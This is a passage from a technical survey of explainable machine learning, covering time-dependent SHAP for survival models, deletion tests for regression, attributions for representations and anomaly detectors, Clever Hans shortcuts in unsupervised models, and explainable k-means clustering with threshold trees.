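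In a test of the methods on 10,000 simulated cases, one feature was harmful before time 2 and protective afterwards. The explanations showed this reversal for CoxTime and DeepHit, two networks that can represent it, but not for DeepSurv, which, like the Cox model, assumes constant effects. For CoxTime, the explanations attributed part of the changing effect to other features, probably because the network itself hadn't separated the effects cleanly.

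GradSHAP(t) was much faster than SurvSHAP(t), especially with many features, and its attributions still added up to nearly the correct total. In a test with five features, both methods ranked the features almost identically and in the correct order, while SurvLIME did not. Attributions can add up to the correct total even when they credit the wrong features, so the agreement on the ranking is more convincing.

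Langbein and colleagues also explained a network that predicts the survival of patients with brain tumours from tissue images and four facts about each patient. For a 43-year-old man, predicted survival was above average in the early months and below average later, a change that a single risk score would not have shown. A mutation in the IDH gene, which doctors associate with a better outlook, raised the prediction throughout, but less at later times. The tissue image lowered it throughout.

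These curves describe features only individually, so *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) extends time-dependent Shapley values to interactions between features. Some features also change during the study. *DynSHAP* (2026) explains models that receive a patient's history, so each attribution belongs to a measurement at a particular time. Choosing replacement values that fit the rest of the record makes these histories more realistic, as it does for rows in ordinary tables.

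Explanations of the ends of survival curves also call for some caution. Krzyziński and colleagues note that good predictions are hard to make near the end of a study, where many records are censored. An explanation can divide the predicted survival at year ten exactly among the input features even if that prediction is little more than a guess.

### Why deletion tests need changing

In a deletion test, the output should fall quickly as the top-ranked features are removed. The usual measure is the area under the curve of outputs, which should be small (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives the example of an albatross photo with an area of 0.27, which roughly means that one has to delete 27% of the pixels before the network stops recognising the bird.

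This interpretation requires a score that starts near 1 and ends near 0. A predicted price may start at 500,000 and end at 340,000, and it can rise and fall along the way. It may even end where it started, as with the two houses that both cost 480,000. The rule that the output should fall quickly therefore makes no sense for predicted prices.

Hama and colleagues therefore measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its two ends. They change the features from one input to another, starting with the feature that should raise the output most. For n features, with f₀ the output at the start and fⱼ the output after j changes, the score is

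ABC = (f₀ + f₁ + … + fₙ) − (n + 1)/2 × (f₀ + fₙ)

where ABC stands for "area between the curves". Going from the average house to the 500,000 house, with prices in thousands, gives:

| Order | Prices along the way | Sum of prices | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area first, then rooms | 340, 460, 500 | 1,300 | +40 |
| Rooms first, then area | 340, 380, 500 | 1,220 | −40 |

The plain sums differ by only about 6% because they mostly reflect how expensive houses are. ABC removes this effect and is positive for the correct order and negative for the wrong one. It is in the same unit as the prediction, and dividing it by the number of features gives 20,000 explained per feature. For the two houses at 480,000, one has 120 m² and 4 rooms and the other has 100 m² and 7 rooms. If the rooms change first, the prediction rises from 480,000 to 540,000 and then returns to 480,000, which gives an ABC of +60,000.

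The deletion version starts with the features that should lower the output most and measures the area below the line. In a model without interactions, random feature orders have an average ABC of zero. Interactions shift this average, but the ABCs of the two versions still sum to zero on average.

A correct explanation can score below the maximum on a test that changes features in order of importance and rewards an early rise in the output. Suppose three features raise the output by 3, 2 and 1 when each changes alone, but the first two overlap, so together they raise it by only 3.5. Their Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Changing the features in that order gives outputs of 0, 3, 3.5 and 4.5. Swapping the last two gives 0, 3, 4 and 4.5, which scores higher because the output rises sooner. Shapley values can miss the best order because they average each feature's effect over all possible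 orders.

Hama and colleagues applied their test to a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, most of them yes-or-no. They compared each house with a real one that differed in at least twelve features, was otherwise similar, and had a very different predicted price. Kernel SHAP did best overall among six methods. Integrated gradients was much faster and did almost as well, even though it has to run the network on inputs between yes and no.

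### Testing sizes as well as rankings

Deletion tests use only the order in which an explanation ranks the features, so an explanation that credits area with 12,000 and rooms with 4,000 instead of 120,000 and 40,000 still gets a perfect score. This error matters little for a heatmap but a lot for an explanation in euros. Letzgus and colleagues therefore measured the squared difference from Shapley values in their own tests. Such a comparison needs a trustworthy reference explanation, which is rarely available for large models.

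In *Validating Explainer Methods*, Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026) propose a set of tests for explanations of numerical predictions and apply them to the electricity use of 1,262 Irish households. To measure faithfulness, they set the feature that supposedly raises the prediction most to its average and record how much the prediction changes, then do the same for the feature that supposedly lowers it most. Keeping the two directions separate prevents rises and falls from cancelling out. Their general formula expresses the change as a percentage of the original prediction, so it would break down for quantities that can be close to zero, such as temperatures.

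SHAP and LIME explained the same model, so their results are comparable. Replacing SHAP's top feature changed the prediction about 6% more than replacing LIME's in one direction and 15% more in the other. Haag and colleagues also included two models simple enough to interpret directly, one of them a linear regression. Replacing the linear regression's top positive feature produced a smaller change than the same test did for SHAP, LIME or the other simple model. But a linear regression's attributions follow directly from its formula, so they can't be unfaithful. The small change means the model is less sensitive to that feature, so this test can't rank explanations of different models.

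Software for such tests is limited. Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, compared six libraries, including their own:

| Library | Evaluation metrics | Supports regression |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | 37 | No |
| OpenXAI | 22 | No |
| BEExAI | 9 | Yes |
| XAI-Bench | 5 | Yes |
| AIX360 | 2 | Yes |
| Captum | 2 | Yes |

The two libraries with the most metrics were only for classification. BEExAI's benchmark covers both classification and regression, and replaces deleted features with zeros on the grounds that a neural network's output is then usually near zero. An output near zero means "undecided" for many classifiers, but in a model of house prices it means a price near zero, unless the user has rescaled the prices so that zero is the average.

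### Tests of forecasts

In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe that almost all explanation methods designed for faithfulness are for classification. They also report that existing forecasting models with built-in explanations score poorly on faithfulness. Their model learns which inputs to use while it learns to forecast, and needs only 14–20% of the observations to predict accurately.

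*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) reports deletion and insertion tests on forecasts of grocery sales. Both gave statistically significant results (p < 0.001 and p < 0.01), which shows that the attributions contain real information about the model, but not that their sizes are right. The study also found that the model relied heavily on promotions for a minority of the sales series and hardly at all for most, so an average over all series would have described neither group well.

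Zhao and colleagues tested TempShap by deleting inputs and measuring how quickly the forecasts lost accuracy. Across three datasets, three types of model and three training runs of each, TempShap's ranking beat the simpler approach of deleting one input at a time in 26 of 27 comparisons. One reason is that many inputs carry the same information. In a simulation with two nearly identical variables, deleting either one did little harm because the other still supplied the information. The simpler approach credited the pair with about half of its joint value, while TempShap credited it with roughly all.

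The sign of the attributions mattered too. TempShap beat PAX-TS, a method based on small local changes to the input, in 24 of the 27 comparisons with the inputs ranked by signed value, but in only 14 when Zhao and colleagues ranked them by absolute value. Deleting inputs in signed order removes the helpful ones first and keeps the misleading ones, which can make the forecasts worse than if the model had no real inputs.

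All of these tests replaced deleted inputs with their averages. When Zhao and colleagues instead used replacement values that fit the remaining inputs, TempShap no longer had an advantage.

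## Representations and anomaly scores learned without labels

Networks trained without labels often return a representation, a vector of perhaps hundreds of numbers that other programs use to group, compare or search the inputs. Unlike a price or a survival curve, a representation isn't something the user asked for. Nobody would ask why its 37th entry is 0.8, because nobody knows what that entry stands for.

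Crabbé and van der Schaar contrast this with a model that predicts a cancer patient's risk of dying with and without treatment. A doctor can choose to have either prediction explained, or the difference between them, which is the effect of the treatment, but can't choose among the entries of a representation in this way.

### One number from a whole representation

Their solution is to explain every entry and weight each explanation by the entry's own value. If aᵢ(fⱼ) is the attribution of feature i for entry j, the feature's overall score is

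bᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) × aᵢ(fⱼ)

This would normally take one explanation per entry. But SHAP, integrated gradients and most other attribution methods are linear, which means that explaining a weighted sum of functions gives the same weighted sum of explanations. One can therefore add the entries up first and explain the total once:

g(z) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) × fⱼ(z) = ⟨f(x), f(z)⟩

Here x is the input being explained, which stays fixed, and z is the altered input that the explanation method feeds to the model. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A feature gets a high score if it moves the representation of z towards that of x.

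For methods with the completeness property, the attributions add up to g(x) minus a constant b₀ (g at the baseline for integrated gradients, the average of g for SHAP). Since g(x) multiplies each entry by itself, the scores add up to the squared length of the representation minus that constant:

Σᵢ bᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ(x)² − b₀ = ‖f(x)‖² − b₀

As an example, take a shop whose network turns a customer's online visits v and store visits s into the representation (2v, v + s). A customer with one online visit and two store visits gets (2, 3). With a baseline of no visits, the scores are:

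| Feature | Attribution for entry 1 | Attribution for entry 2 | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online visits | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
| Store visits | 0 | 2 | 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 13 |

The squared length is 2² + 3² = 13, and the constant is zero because the baseline's representation is (0, 0). If the baseline is a customer with half as many visits of each kind, the constant is 6.5 and both scores halve.

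Crabbé and van der Schaar justify the weights by pointing out that entries are usually the activations of neurons, so an inactive neuron has the value zero and drops out. This works only if zero really means "inactive". Suppose the shop's network added 10 to the first entry for every customer. The distances between customers would stay the same, and so would any grouping based on those distances, but the scores would change from 7 and 6 to 27 and 6. Subtracting the average representation first would avoid this. (Rotating all the vectors is harmless, because it doesn't change inner products.)

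### Tests on images and heart recordings

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the idea on three networks. Two were autoencoders, which compress an input into a representation and then try to rebuild it. One cleaned up noisy handwritten digits and the other rebuilt heart recordings. The third network, SimCLR, learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photo.

Masking the highest-scoring pixels or time points moved the representation much further than masking random ones, and integrated gradients did best for all three networks. When training examples were ranked by their importance to a test image's representation, the top-ranked examples belonged to the same class as the test image far more often than the bottom-ranked ones, although the networks were trained without class labels.

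They then compared four networks trained on the same digits, one each for rebuilding the image, removing noise, filling in missing parts and classifying. The correlations between their attribution maps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44. The classifier's maps differed from the other networks' maps no more than those differed from each other, so training with labels made no special difference, at least to which pixels the maps highlighted.

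Disentangled models are trained so that each entry responds to a single factor, such as an object's position or size, which might avoid the need for the weighted sum. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of them on each of two image collections, using three strengths of disentanglement, and checked whether the maps of different entries became more distinct. As disentanglement increased, the correlation between maps fell slightly on the digits (a rank correlation of −0.15) but rose on images of simple shapes (0.43).

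The second result is less surprising because both the position and the size of a square are visible at its edges, so two entries with different meanings can depend on the same pixels. A heatmap shows where an entry gets its information, but not what the entry measures there. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the weighted sum loses little, since the separate maps were already hard to interpret.

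### Why two inputs look similar

People usually use representations to compare inputs, such as when finding similar photos or grouping similar documents, so the more natural question is often why the network scores two inputs as similar. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner et al., 2020) answers this question with BiLRP, a method that explains the similarity score ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩, where x′ is now the second input.

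An eye in one photo makes two photos similar only if something in the other photo matches it. BiLRP therefore gives credit to pairs of features, one from each input. For a linear network f(x) = Wx, the pairs follow from multiplying out the inner product:

⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = Σᵢ Σₖ ⟨Wᵢ, Wₖ⟩ × xᵢ × x′ₖ

Wᵢ is the column of W that belongs to feature i. In the shop example, the columns are (2, 1) for online visits and (0, 1) for store visits. A second customer with two online visits and one store visit has the representation (4, 3), so the similarity to the first customer is 2 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 17. It splits up like this:

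| | Second customer's online visits | Second customer's store visits |
|---|---|---|
| First customer's online visits | 10 | 1 |
| First customer's store visits | 4 | 2 |

Comparing the first customer with themselves and adding up each row gives 7 and 6, the same scores as before. The pairs also show what each feature was matched with.

A deep network isn't linear, so BiLRP works backwards through it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It runs LRP on both inputs for every entry of the representation, multiplies the results for each pair of features and adds them up over the entries:

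Rᵢₖ = Σⱼ LRPᵢ(fⱼ, x) × LRPₖ(fⱼ, x′)

Two 128 by 128 pixel images have about 268 million pixel pairs, too many to be practical, so Eberle and colleagues merge neighbouring pixels before drawing the result. They also compress the representation to 100 entries to save time. In networks with ReLU layers and no added constants, the pairs' scores sum exactly to the similarity. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes a method related to BiLRP that is based on integrated gradients, and notes that researchers have since applied BiLRP to text.

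To test BiLRP against a known answer, Eberle and colleagues wrote a program that counts matching digits in two six-digit sequences, then trained a network until it reproduced the program's output almost perfectly. BiLRP's explanations were closer to the true matches than those of three simpler methods, but it needed a good setting of the parameter that controls how strongly LRP favours positive contributions. They could look for a good setting because they knew the true matches, which a user with real photos doesn't.

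On real photos, some matches were sensible, such as the eyes of two birds, but others were not. In a video of a footballer taking a corner, part of the similarity between frames came from the corner flag, which doesn't move.

The most convincing result comes from Eberle and colleagues, who compared explanations of face similarity at two depths of VGG-16, a standard image network. At the last layer before the classifier, the explanations covered only a few details such as the eyes or nose, while at a middle layer they covered much more of the face. This suggested that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart. To check, they trained simple classifiers on each layer to recognise 605 people, which reached 62% accuracy using the middle layer and 19% using the last.

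### Anomaly scores and misplaced blame

Anomaly detectors avoid the problem of choosing an output, since they already return a single number. Some measure the distance from an input to the nearest normal examples, and others estimate how improbable the input is. A third kind trains an autoencoder on normal data and uses the reconstruction error

e(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where x̂ is the rebuilt input. The detector has only learned to rebuild normal inputs, so a large error suggests an anomaly. The sum also seems to come with a free explanation, because each feature has its own error.

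Explaining an anomaly score by each feature's reconstruction error can point to the wrong feature. For example, suppose a motor's temperature normally rises twice as far above its average as its casing's temperature does. The motor's sensor breaks and reads 10 above average, while the casing stays at its average, so the reading is (10, 0). A detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data by keeping only the directions in which they vary most, has learned that normal readings have the form (2t, t). It reconstructs the reading as the closest such pair, (8, 4), so the squared error is 2² = 4 for the broken sensor and 4² = 16 for the working one.

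*Analyzing Business Process Anomalies Using Autoencoders* (2018) describes an earlier detector for business records that showed the same weakness in practice. When someone skipped a step, all later steps moved forward by one place, and each had a high error.

*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019) addresses this by picking the features with the largest errors, then using SHAP to find which inputs produced each rebuilt value. In the motor example, the casing's rebuilt value of 4 comes entirely from the motor's reading, so the method would correctly point to the motor's sensor.

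But the same readings could also occur if the motor really is hot and a casing sensor is stuck at 0 when it should show 5. The detector gets identical numbers in both cases, so no explanation of its score can show which one occurred. Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) note in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* that, in general, strictly locating a fault requires a physical or causal model of the system.

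### Shapley values for anomaly scores

*Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (Takeishi, 2019) defines v(S) in the Shapley formula as the expected reconstruction error when only the features in S are known. With probabilistic PCA, this expectation can be computed exactly, including the dependence between features that SHAP's usual approximation ignores.

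He tested it on eleven features of cars sold in 2004, such as weight and engine size. In each of 957 trials, he replaced one value of one car with the largest value of that feature in the test data, then checked which feature each method attributed the anomaly to.

| Method | Altered feature ranked first | Altered feature in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reconstruction error | 32% | 61% |
| Shapley values | 48% | 80% |

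Raw errors were at a disadvantage because PCA kept eight components for eleven features. If the rest of the record is normal, on average only 3/11 (27%) of the error caused by a faulty feature therefore stays on that feature. The Shapley values did clearly better, but they still ranked the wrong feature first in more than half of the trials. In some of those trials the faulty feature was probably impossible to identify, since giving the largest engine size to a car that already has a huge engine hardly creates an anomaly.

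For most detectors, nobody can calculate these expectations exactly. Estimating them is also risky, because the known features may include the anomalous one, and the training data don't show what normally accompanies an abnormal value. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore replace the expectation with a minimum:

v(S) = the lowest score e(y) among inputs y near x that agree with x on the features in S

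This assumes that the unknown features are as normal as possible. In the motor example, each reading is normal on its own, so v is 0 for either sensor alone. Together they score 20, and each sensor gets 10. This split is fairer than 4 and 16 because the readings don't show which sensor is broken. Finding the minimum for every set of features would take too long, so in practice the method solves one minimisation per feature plus one more, and combines the solutions.

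They compared it with six other methods on six datasets and four types of detector. In each test, they added noise to one feature of a normal input and checked where each method ranked that feature. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, averaged over the six datasets, which is 1 if the altered feature always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The first detector is an autoencoder that uses its reconstruction error as the anomaly score, and the second estimates the probability density of normal data.

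| Explanation | Reconstruction error | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature's own part of the score | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Kernel SHAP, typical training examples as baselines | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Kernel SHAP, nearest training examples as baselines | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Shapley values with the minimum | 0.72 | 0.78 |

The new method helps a lot with density scores. With reconstruction errors, it is no better than using each feature's error directly, which takes no extra computation. Takeishi and Kawahara suspect that their test favors the simpler approach because they added the noise without regard to the other features. The poor result for ordinary Kernel SHAP matters more in practice, since many people use it with autoencoders.

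Every explanation method performed poorly on some detectors. For one that combines an autoencoder with a density model, no explanation of the anomaly score got above 0.19 on heart data with 274 features. Results were also less consistent on real anomalies. The true causes of those anomalies were unknown, so Takeishi and Kawahara instead used the features that differed most between the normal and anomalous groups.

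*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (October 2026), a benchmark, is more discouraging about reading explanations directly from the detector. It took three detectors that were good at finding anomalies in multi-sensor recordings and used their scores for individual sensors to locate the problem. The results were almost indistinguishable from random guessing. They were worst for disk faults, which affected only 4 to 12 sensors on average, and best for a fault that affected about 140. Shapley values might do better, but the benchmark didn't apply them in this test.

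People also apply standard explanation methods to anomaly scores without such checks. Ahangar, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI-Driven Quality and Condition Monitoring in Smart Manufacturing*, explain a detector of unusual machine sounds and interpret the results in physical terms, but they don't measure whether the explanations are faithful. *Feature-driven anomaly flagging in obscured active galactic nucleus light curves with autoencoders* (2026) trains a second model to predict the reconstruction error and runs SHAP on that model, which adds another possible source of error. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds that it hasn't adequately addressed the reliability and stability of such explanations.

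### Right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's gestures. Machine-learning researchers use his name for models that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for such models among detectors of manufacturing defects. They explained each detector's scores with a form of LRP and compared the heatmaps with defects that people had marked. These are three of the worst cases:

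| Detector | Product | Detection accuracy (area under the ROC curve) | Match between heatmap and marked defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Wood | 95% | 32% |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95% | 26% |
| Deep one-class network | Toothbrush | 96% | 20% |

The cause differs between the three detectors. Because the images have so many pixels, the density model mostly measures how far an image is from the average image, so ordinary wood grain affects its score more than a few small holes do. The autoencoder reconstructed a large stain in the middle of a bottle better than fine details at the edge. The deep network measures distances between features it learned for another task, and some defects barely change those features. Kauffmann and Ruff's team therefore attribute the problem more to the design of the detectors than to the data.

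A poor match doesn't prove that a detector works badly, since the heatmap could be wrong. To find out, one has to change the suspicious part of the input and see what happens. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* with a simple detector that compares the pixels of a product photo with those of defect-free photos. The detector did surprisingly well on five kinds of product, but explanations that used a virtual layer to separate frequencies showed that part of its score came from very fine background detail.

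If so, the detector should perform worse when that detail disappears. The researchers replaced the software that shrinks the photos with software that also smooths them slightly, which most people would consider an improvement. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. For example, a detector might flag any photo scoring above 10. If a defect adds 6 and background noise adds 5, the total of 11 would be flagged, but if smoothing reduces the noise to 2, the total would fall to 8 and the detector would miss the defect.

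The explanation also suggested that blurring every photo before detection would fix the problem. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80 after the software change. With blurring, it was 0.94 before the change and 0.93 after. PatchCore, a much more sophisticated detector, had a milder form of the same weakness (its score fell from 0.92 to 0.85), and blurring fixed that too.

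### Printed text on chest X-rays

The same paper examined PubMedCLIP, a network that turns medical images into representations. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on these representations to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. But the X-rays came from two collections. The classifier was right about every image from the first, which included only patients without COVID-19. In the second, which was more varied, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it.

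BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because of text printed on both images. Finding this did not require the diagnoses or knowing which collection each image came from.

The 40% deserves some caution because it represents only ten of the test set's 25 patients without COVID-19 from the second collection. The training data could also explain the result. Every COVID-19 image but only 6% of the others came from the second collection, so a classifier could do well in training by learning to recognise the collection. Printed text may be one way to recognise it, but is probably not the only one.

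The evidence about text is stronger for CLIP, the general image network that PubMedCLIP is based on. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched photos of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When Kauffmann and colleagues put the logo on every truck photo, so that it no longer distinguished the types of truck, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. After they removed the internal signals that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo was 85.0%. Two other networks, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, did not use the logo but recognised fish partly by the people holding them.

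These figures come from the 2024 preprint of the study, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. BIFOLD, the researchers' institute, warns in *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* that such networks can become a single point of failure because so many other models build on them. In later work on shortcuts, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues (2025) found and reduced reliance on image artefacts in three types of network across four medical datasets.

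Some unsupervised models can therefore be explained, and the explanations for the product photos and the trucks passed a more demanding test than most explanations of classifiers have. In both cases, the explanation revealed a hidden weakness, an experiment confirmed it, and a repair based on the explanation worked.

These cases worked because the researchers had a meaningful number to explain, either an anomaly score or a similarity, and could recognise a bad reason for it. A logo is clearly irrelevant, but a strange match between two sensor recordings may reflect a shortcut in the model or a real discovery. Researchers also have to choose which pairs to examine, because BiLRP explains one pair at a time and even the 140 X-rays in the test set form 9,730 pairs.

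## Clusters: explaining groups through a substitute model

Unlike anomaly scores and similarities, the group numbers that most clustering software returns don't measure anything. People therefore usually train a classifier to predict the group numbers, then explain the classifier instead.

For example, suppose a shop records how many times each of six customers visited its website and its store in a month. The records, with online visits first, are (0, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (4, 2). The first three customers each visited the store two more times than the website, and the other three each visited the website two more times than the store.

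The best-known clustering algorithm, k-means, searches for k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With k = 2, the centres are (1, 3) and (3, 1). In each group, one customer is at the centre and the other two are at a squared distance of 2 from it, so the total squared distance is 8.

### The usual practice

An analyst who wants to explain such groups typically takes four steps:

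1. Cluster the data.
2. Treat each point's cluster number as its class label.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the features.
4. Explain the classifier, for instance with SHAP.

*An Explainable Unsupervised-to-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Dietary Pattern Discovery* (2026) explained clusters in data from the UK's national dietary survey by training three classifiers on the cluster labels and applying SHAP to the best one. The paper concedes that this can look circular, since the labels come from the same dietary features the classifier uses. It therefore takes high accuracy to mean that a classifier can reproduce the clusters for new participants, not that the clusters predict anything about health.

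The labels leave out much of the information in the clustering. The customer at (2, 4) has a squared distance of 2 to one centre and 10 to the other. For a customer averaging 2 online and 2.1 store visits, the squared distances would be 1.81 and 2.21, so this customer is almost equally far from both centres. Both customers get the same label, and a classifier trained on the labels can be equally confident about both. Some clustering methods report uncertain membership, but that information is also lost when each point is given a single label.

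The explanation also doesn't show whether the number of clusters suits the data, because the classifier takes that number as given. k-means returns as many groups as the user requests, even if the data contain none. If customers' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 70, k-means with k = 2 splits them at about 45. A classifier can learn this boundary almost perfectly, and SHAP will correctly show that age determines the group, even though the customers don't form two distinct groups.

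The classifier will also put some points in the wrong group, and the explanation then gives reasons for a group the point isn't in. Even when the classifier is right, a list of important features may not describe the group. *Beyond Feature Importance* (2026) notes that shuffling features in a random forest trained on cluster labels identifies influential variables but doesn't directly reveal patterns that involve several of them. In the shop example, both features matter equally, but the difference between their values separates the groups.

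### Threshold trees

If the substitute is a small decision tree, people can read it without SHAP. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020) studied threshold trees, which compare one feature with one threshold at each branching point and have one leaf per cluster. The price of explainability is the tree's clustering cost divided by the lowest cost possible when the clusters don't have to come from such a tree.

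For two clusters, the tree is a single cut. These are the possible cuts on online visits in the shop example:

| Customers in the first group | Cost of first group | Cost of second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 online visits | 0 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| At most 1 | 1 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| At most 2 | 11.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| At most 3 | 15.2 | 0 | 15.2 |

Cuts on store visits give the same four totals. The best tree therefore costs 12.5, and the price is 12.5 / 8 ≈ 1.56. Four cuts tie for best, two on online visits and two on store visits. Whichever cut the software picks, the explanation omits the other feature.

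The cut at one online visit moves the customer at (2, 4) to the other group. If the shop adopts the tree's groups, the explanation is right for all six customers, but the groups are looser than the k-means groups. If it keeps the k-means groups and uses the tree only to explain them, the explanation is wrong for one of the six customers.

A high share of correct labels doesn't guarantee a good clustering. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with two tight clusters of 500 points each, around (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and a third cluster of two points far above them, at (−2, v) and (2, v). ID3, a standard algorithm for training decision trees, first separates the two large clusters, because that split best separates the labels. But it also separates the two distant points, so with only three leaves, one of them has to share a leaf with a large cluster.

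Such a tree labels 1,001 of the 1,002 points correctly. But if v is 100, the one misplaced point raises the k-means cost from about 8 to almost 10,000, and a larger v raises it further. A tree that splits off the distant pair first avoids the problem.

Dasgupta and colleagues therefore grow the tree differently. Their algorithm starts from the centres of an existing clustering and repeatedly picks the cut that separates the fewest points from their centres, until each leaf contains one centre. Unlike ID3, it has a guaranteed bound on the final cost.

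### How high the price can go

Researchers have mainly studied the worst case over all datasets, for both k-means and k-medians, which measures distance by adding the absolute differences in each feature instead of their squares. For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the best single cut gives a total distance from points to their cluster centers of at most 4 times the unrestricted optimum for k-means and at most 2 times for k-medians.

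For more clusters, *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (Gupta, Pittu and colleagues, 2023) gives the best general bounds. In the table, O(k) means growth at most proportional to k, and Ω(k) means growth at least proportional to k.

| Worst-case price for k clusters | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound in 2020 | O(k) | O(k²) |
| Upper bound since 2023 | 1 + Hₖ₋₁ | O(k ln ln k) |
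| Lower bound | about ln k | Ω(k) |

Here Hₖ₋₁ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), which grows like ln k. For ten clusters, the k-medians bound is about 3.83. The upper and lower bounds for k-medians nearly match, while a small gap remains for k-means. *SpEx* (2025) gives the same upper bound for k-means.

A very simple algorithm achieves the k-medians bound on average. It picks cuts at random from all those that separate at least two of the remaining centres. To see why this works, take a single point at the origin, with one centre at distance 1 along one axis and another at distance 9 along a second axis. A random cut separates the point from the near centre with probability 1/10, because only 1 of the 10 units of length lies on that side. The expected distance is then

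0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

If the far centre moves further away, a bad cut adds more distance but becomes less likely, so the expected distance approaches 2 without reaching it.

The argument extends to k centres on separate axes, at distances d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ dₖ with sum D. With probability d₁/D, the first cut removes the nearest centre. The point then ends up, on average, no further away than the mean of the other distances, because distant centres are more likely to be cut off early. Otherwise the nearest centre remains among k − 1 centres, and the bound for k − 1 applies. So

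expected distance ≤ (d₁/D) × (D − d₁)/(k − 1) + (1 + Hₖ₋₂) × d₁ ≤ (1 + Hₖ₋₁) × d₁

The second step holds because the first term is at most d₁/(k − 1), which turns Hₖ₋₂ into Hₖ₋₁. Several research groups had found this argument. But centres usually don't lie on separate axes, so one cut can remove several at once, and a distant centre can be the most likely to survive. Gupta and colleagues solved this harder case.

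*Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that later proved that an algorithm without randomness can also achieve 1 + Hₖ₋₁ if the number of clusters or features is fixed.

Trees often do much better on real data than in the worst case. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that when clusters are far apart and have few extreme points, a tree can do nearly as well on the k-medians objective as the best unrestricted clustering, even if there are many clusters. More complicated trees can also reduce the loss in quality. *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024) reviews work that allows more leaves than clusters, and *SpEx* cites an extended kind of tree that can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though it is arguably harder to understand.

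Even an ordinary threshold tree can be hard to read. Dasgupta and colleagues constructed a dataset with k clusters in which any good tree must use k − 1 features. With 20 clusters, explaining why a point belongs to one of them can therefore take 19 comparisons.

### Rewriting k-means as a neural network

For k-means, a substitute that makes mistakes is unnecessary. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, showed how to rewrite a finished k-means model as a two-layer neural network that gives exactly the same assignments, without any training. If μ_c is the centre of the cluster in question and μₖ the centre of a competing cluster, the network computes

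hₖ(x) = 2(μ_c − μₖ)ᵀx + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

f_c(x) = the smallest hₖ(x) over all competing clusters

Expanding the squares shows that hₖ is the squared distance to the competing centre minus the squared distance to the point's own centre. The score f_c is therefore positive inside the cluster and zero on its boundary, and it retains distance information that cluster labels don't contain.

In the shop example, the score for the first group is 4 × (store visits − online visits). With only two clusters, the method's attributions equal Shapley values, with the midpoint between the two centres, here (2, 2), as the baseline:

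| Customer | Online visits | Store visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | +8 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 3) | +4 | +4 | 8 |
| (2, 4) | 0 | +8 | 8 |

All three customers belong to the group equally strongly, but for different reasons. The first rarely goes online and the third often goes to the store, so no single cut could express these differences.

With more clusters, the method first divides the score among the competitors, giving each a weight of exp(−βhₖ), where β is one over the average score. If the average score is 8 and a point has h = 8 for one competitor and h = 40 for another, the nearer one gets 98% of the score. The method then divides each share among the features. A user can also look at one competitor at a time. In Kauffmann and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the explanation for a 3 highlighted two empty areas on its left side, which would turn it into an 8 if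 filled in.

In a deletion test, their method did better than two simple gradient methods but worse than integrated gradients and a linear surrogate. The last two take much longer to compute, and they had an advantage because they used the same replacement values as the test.

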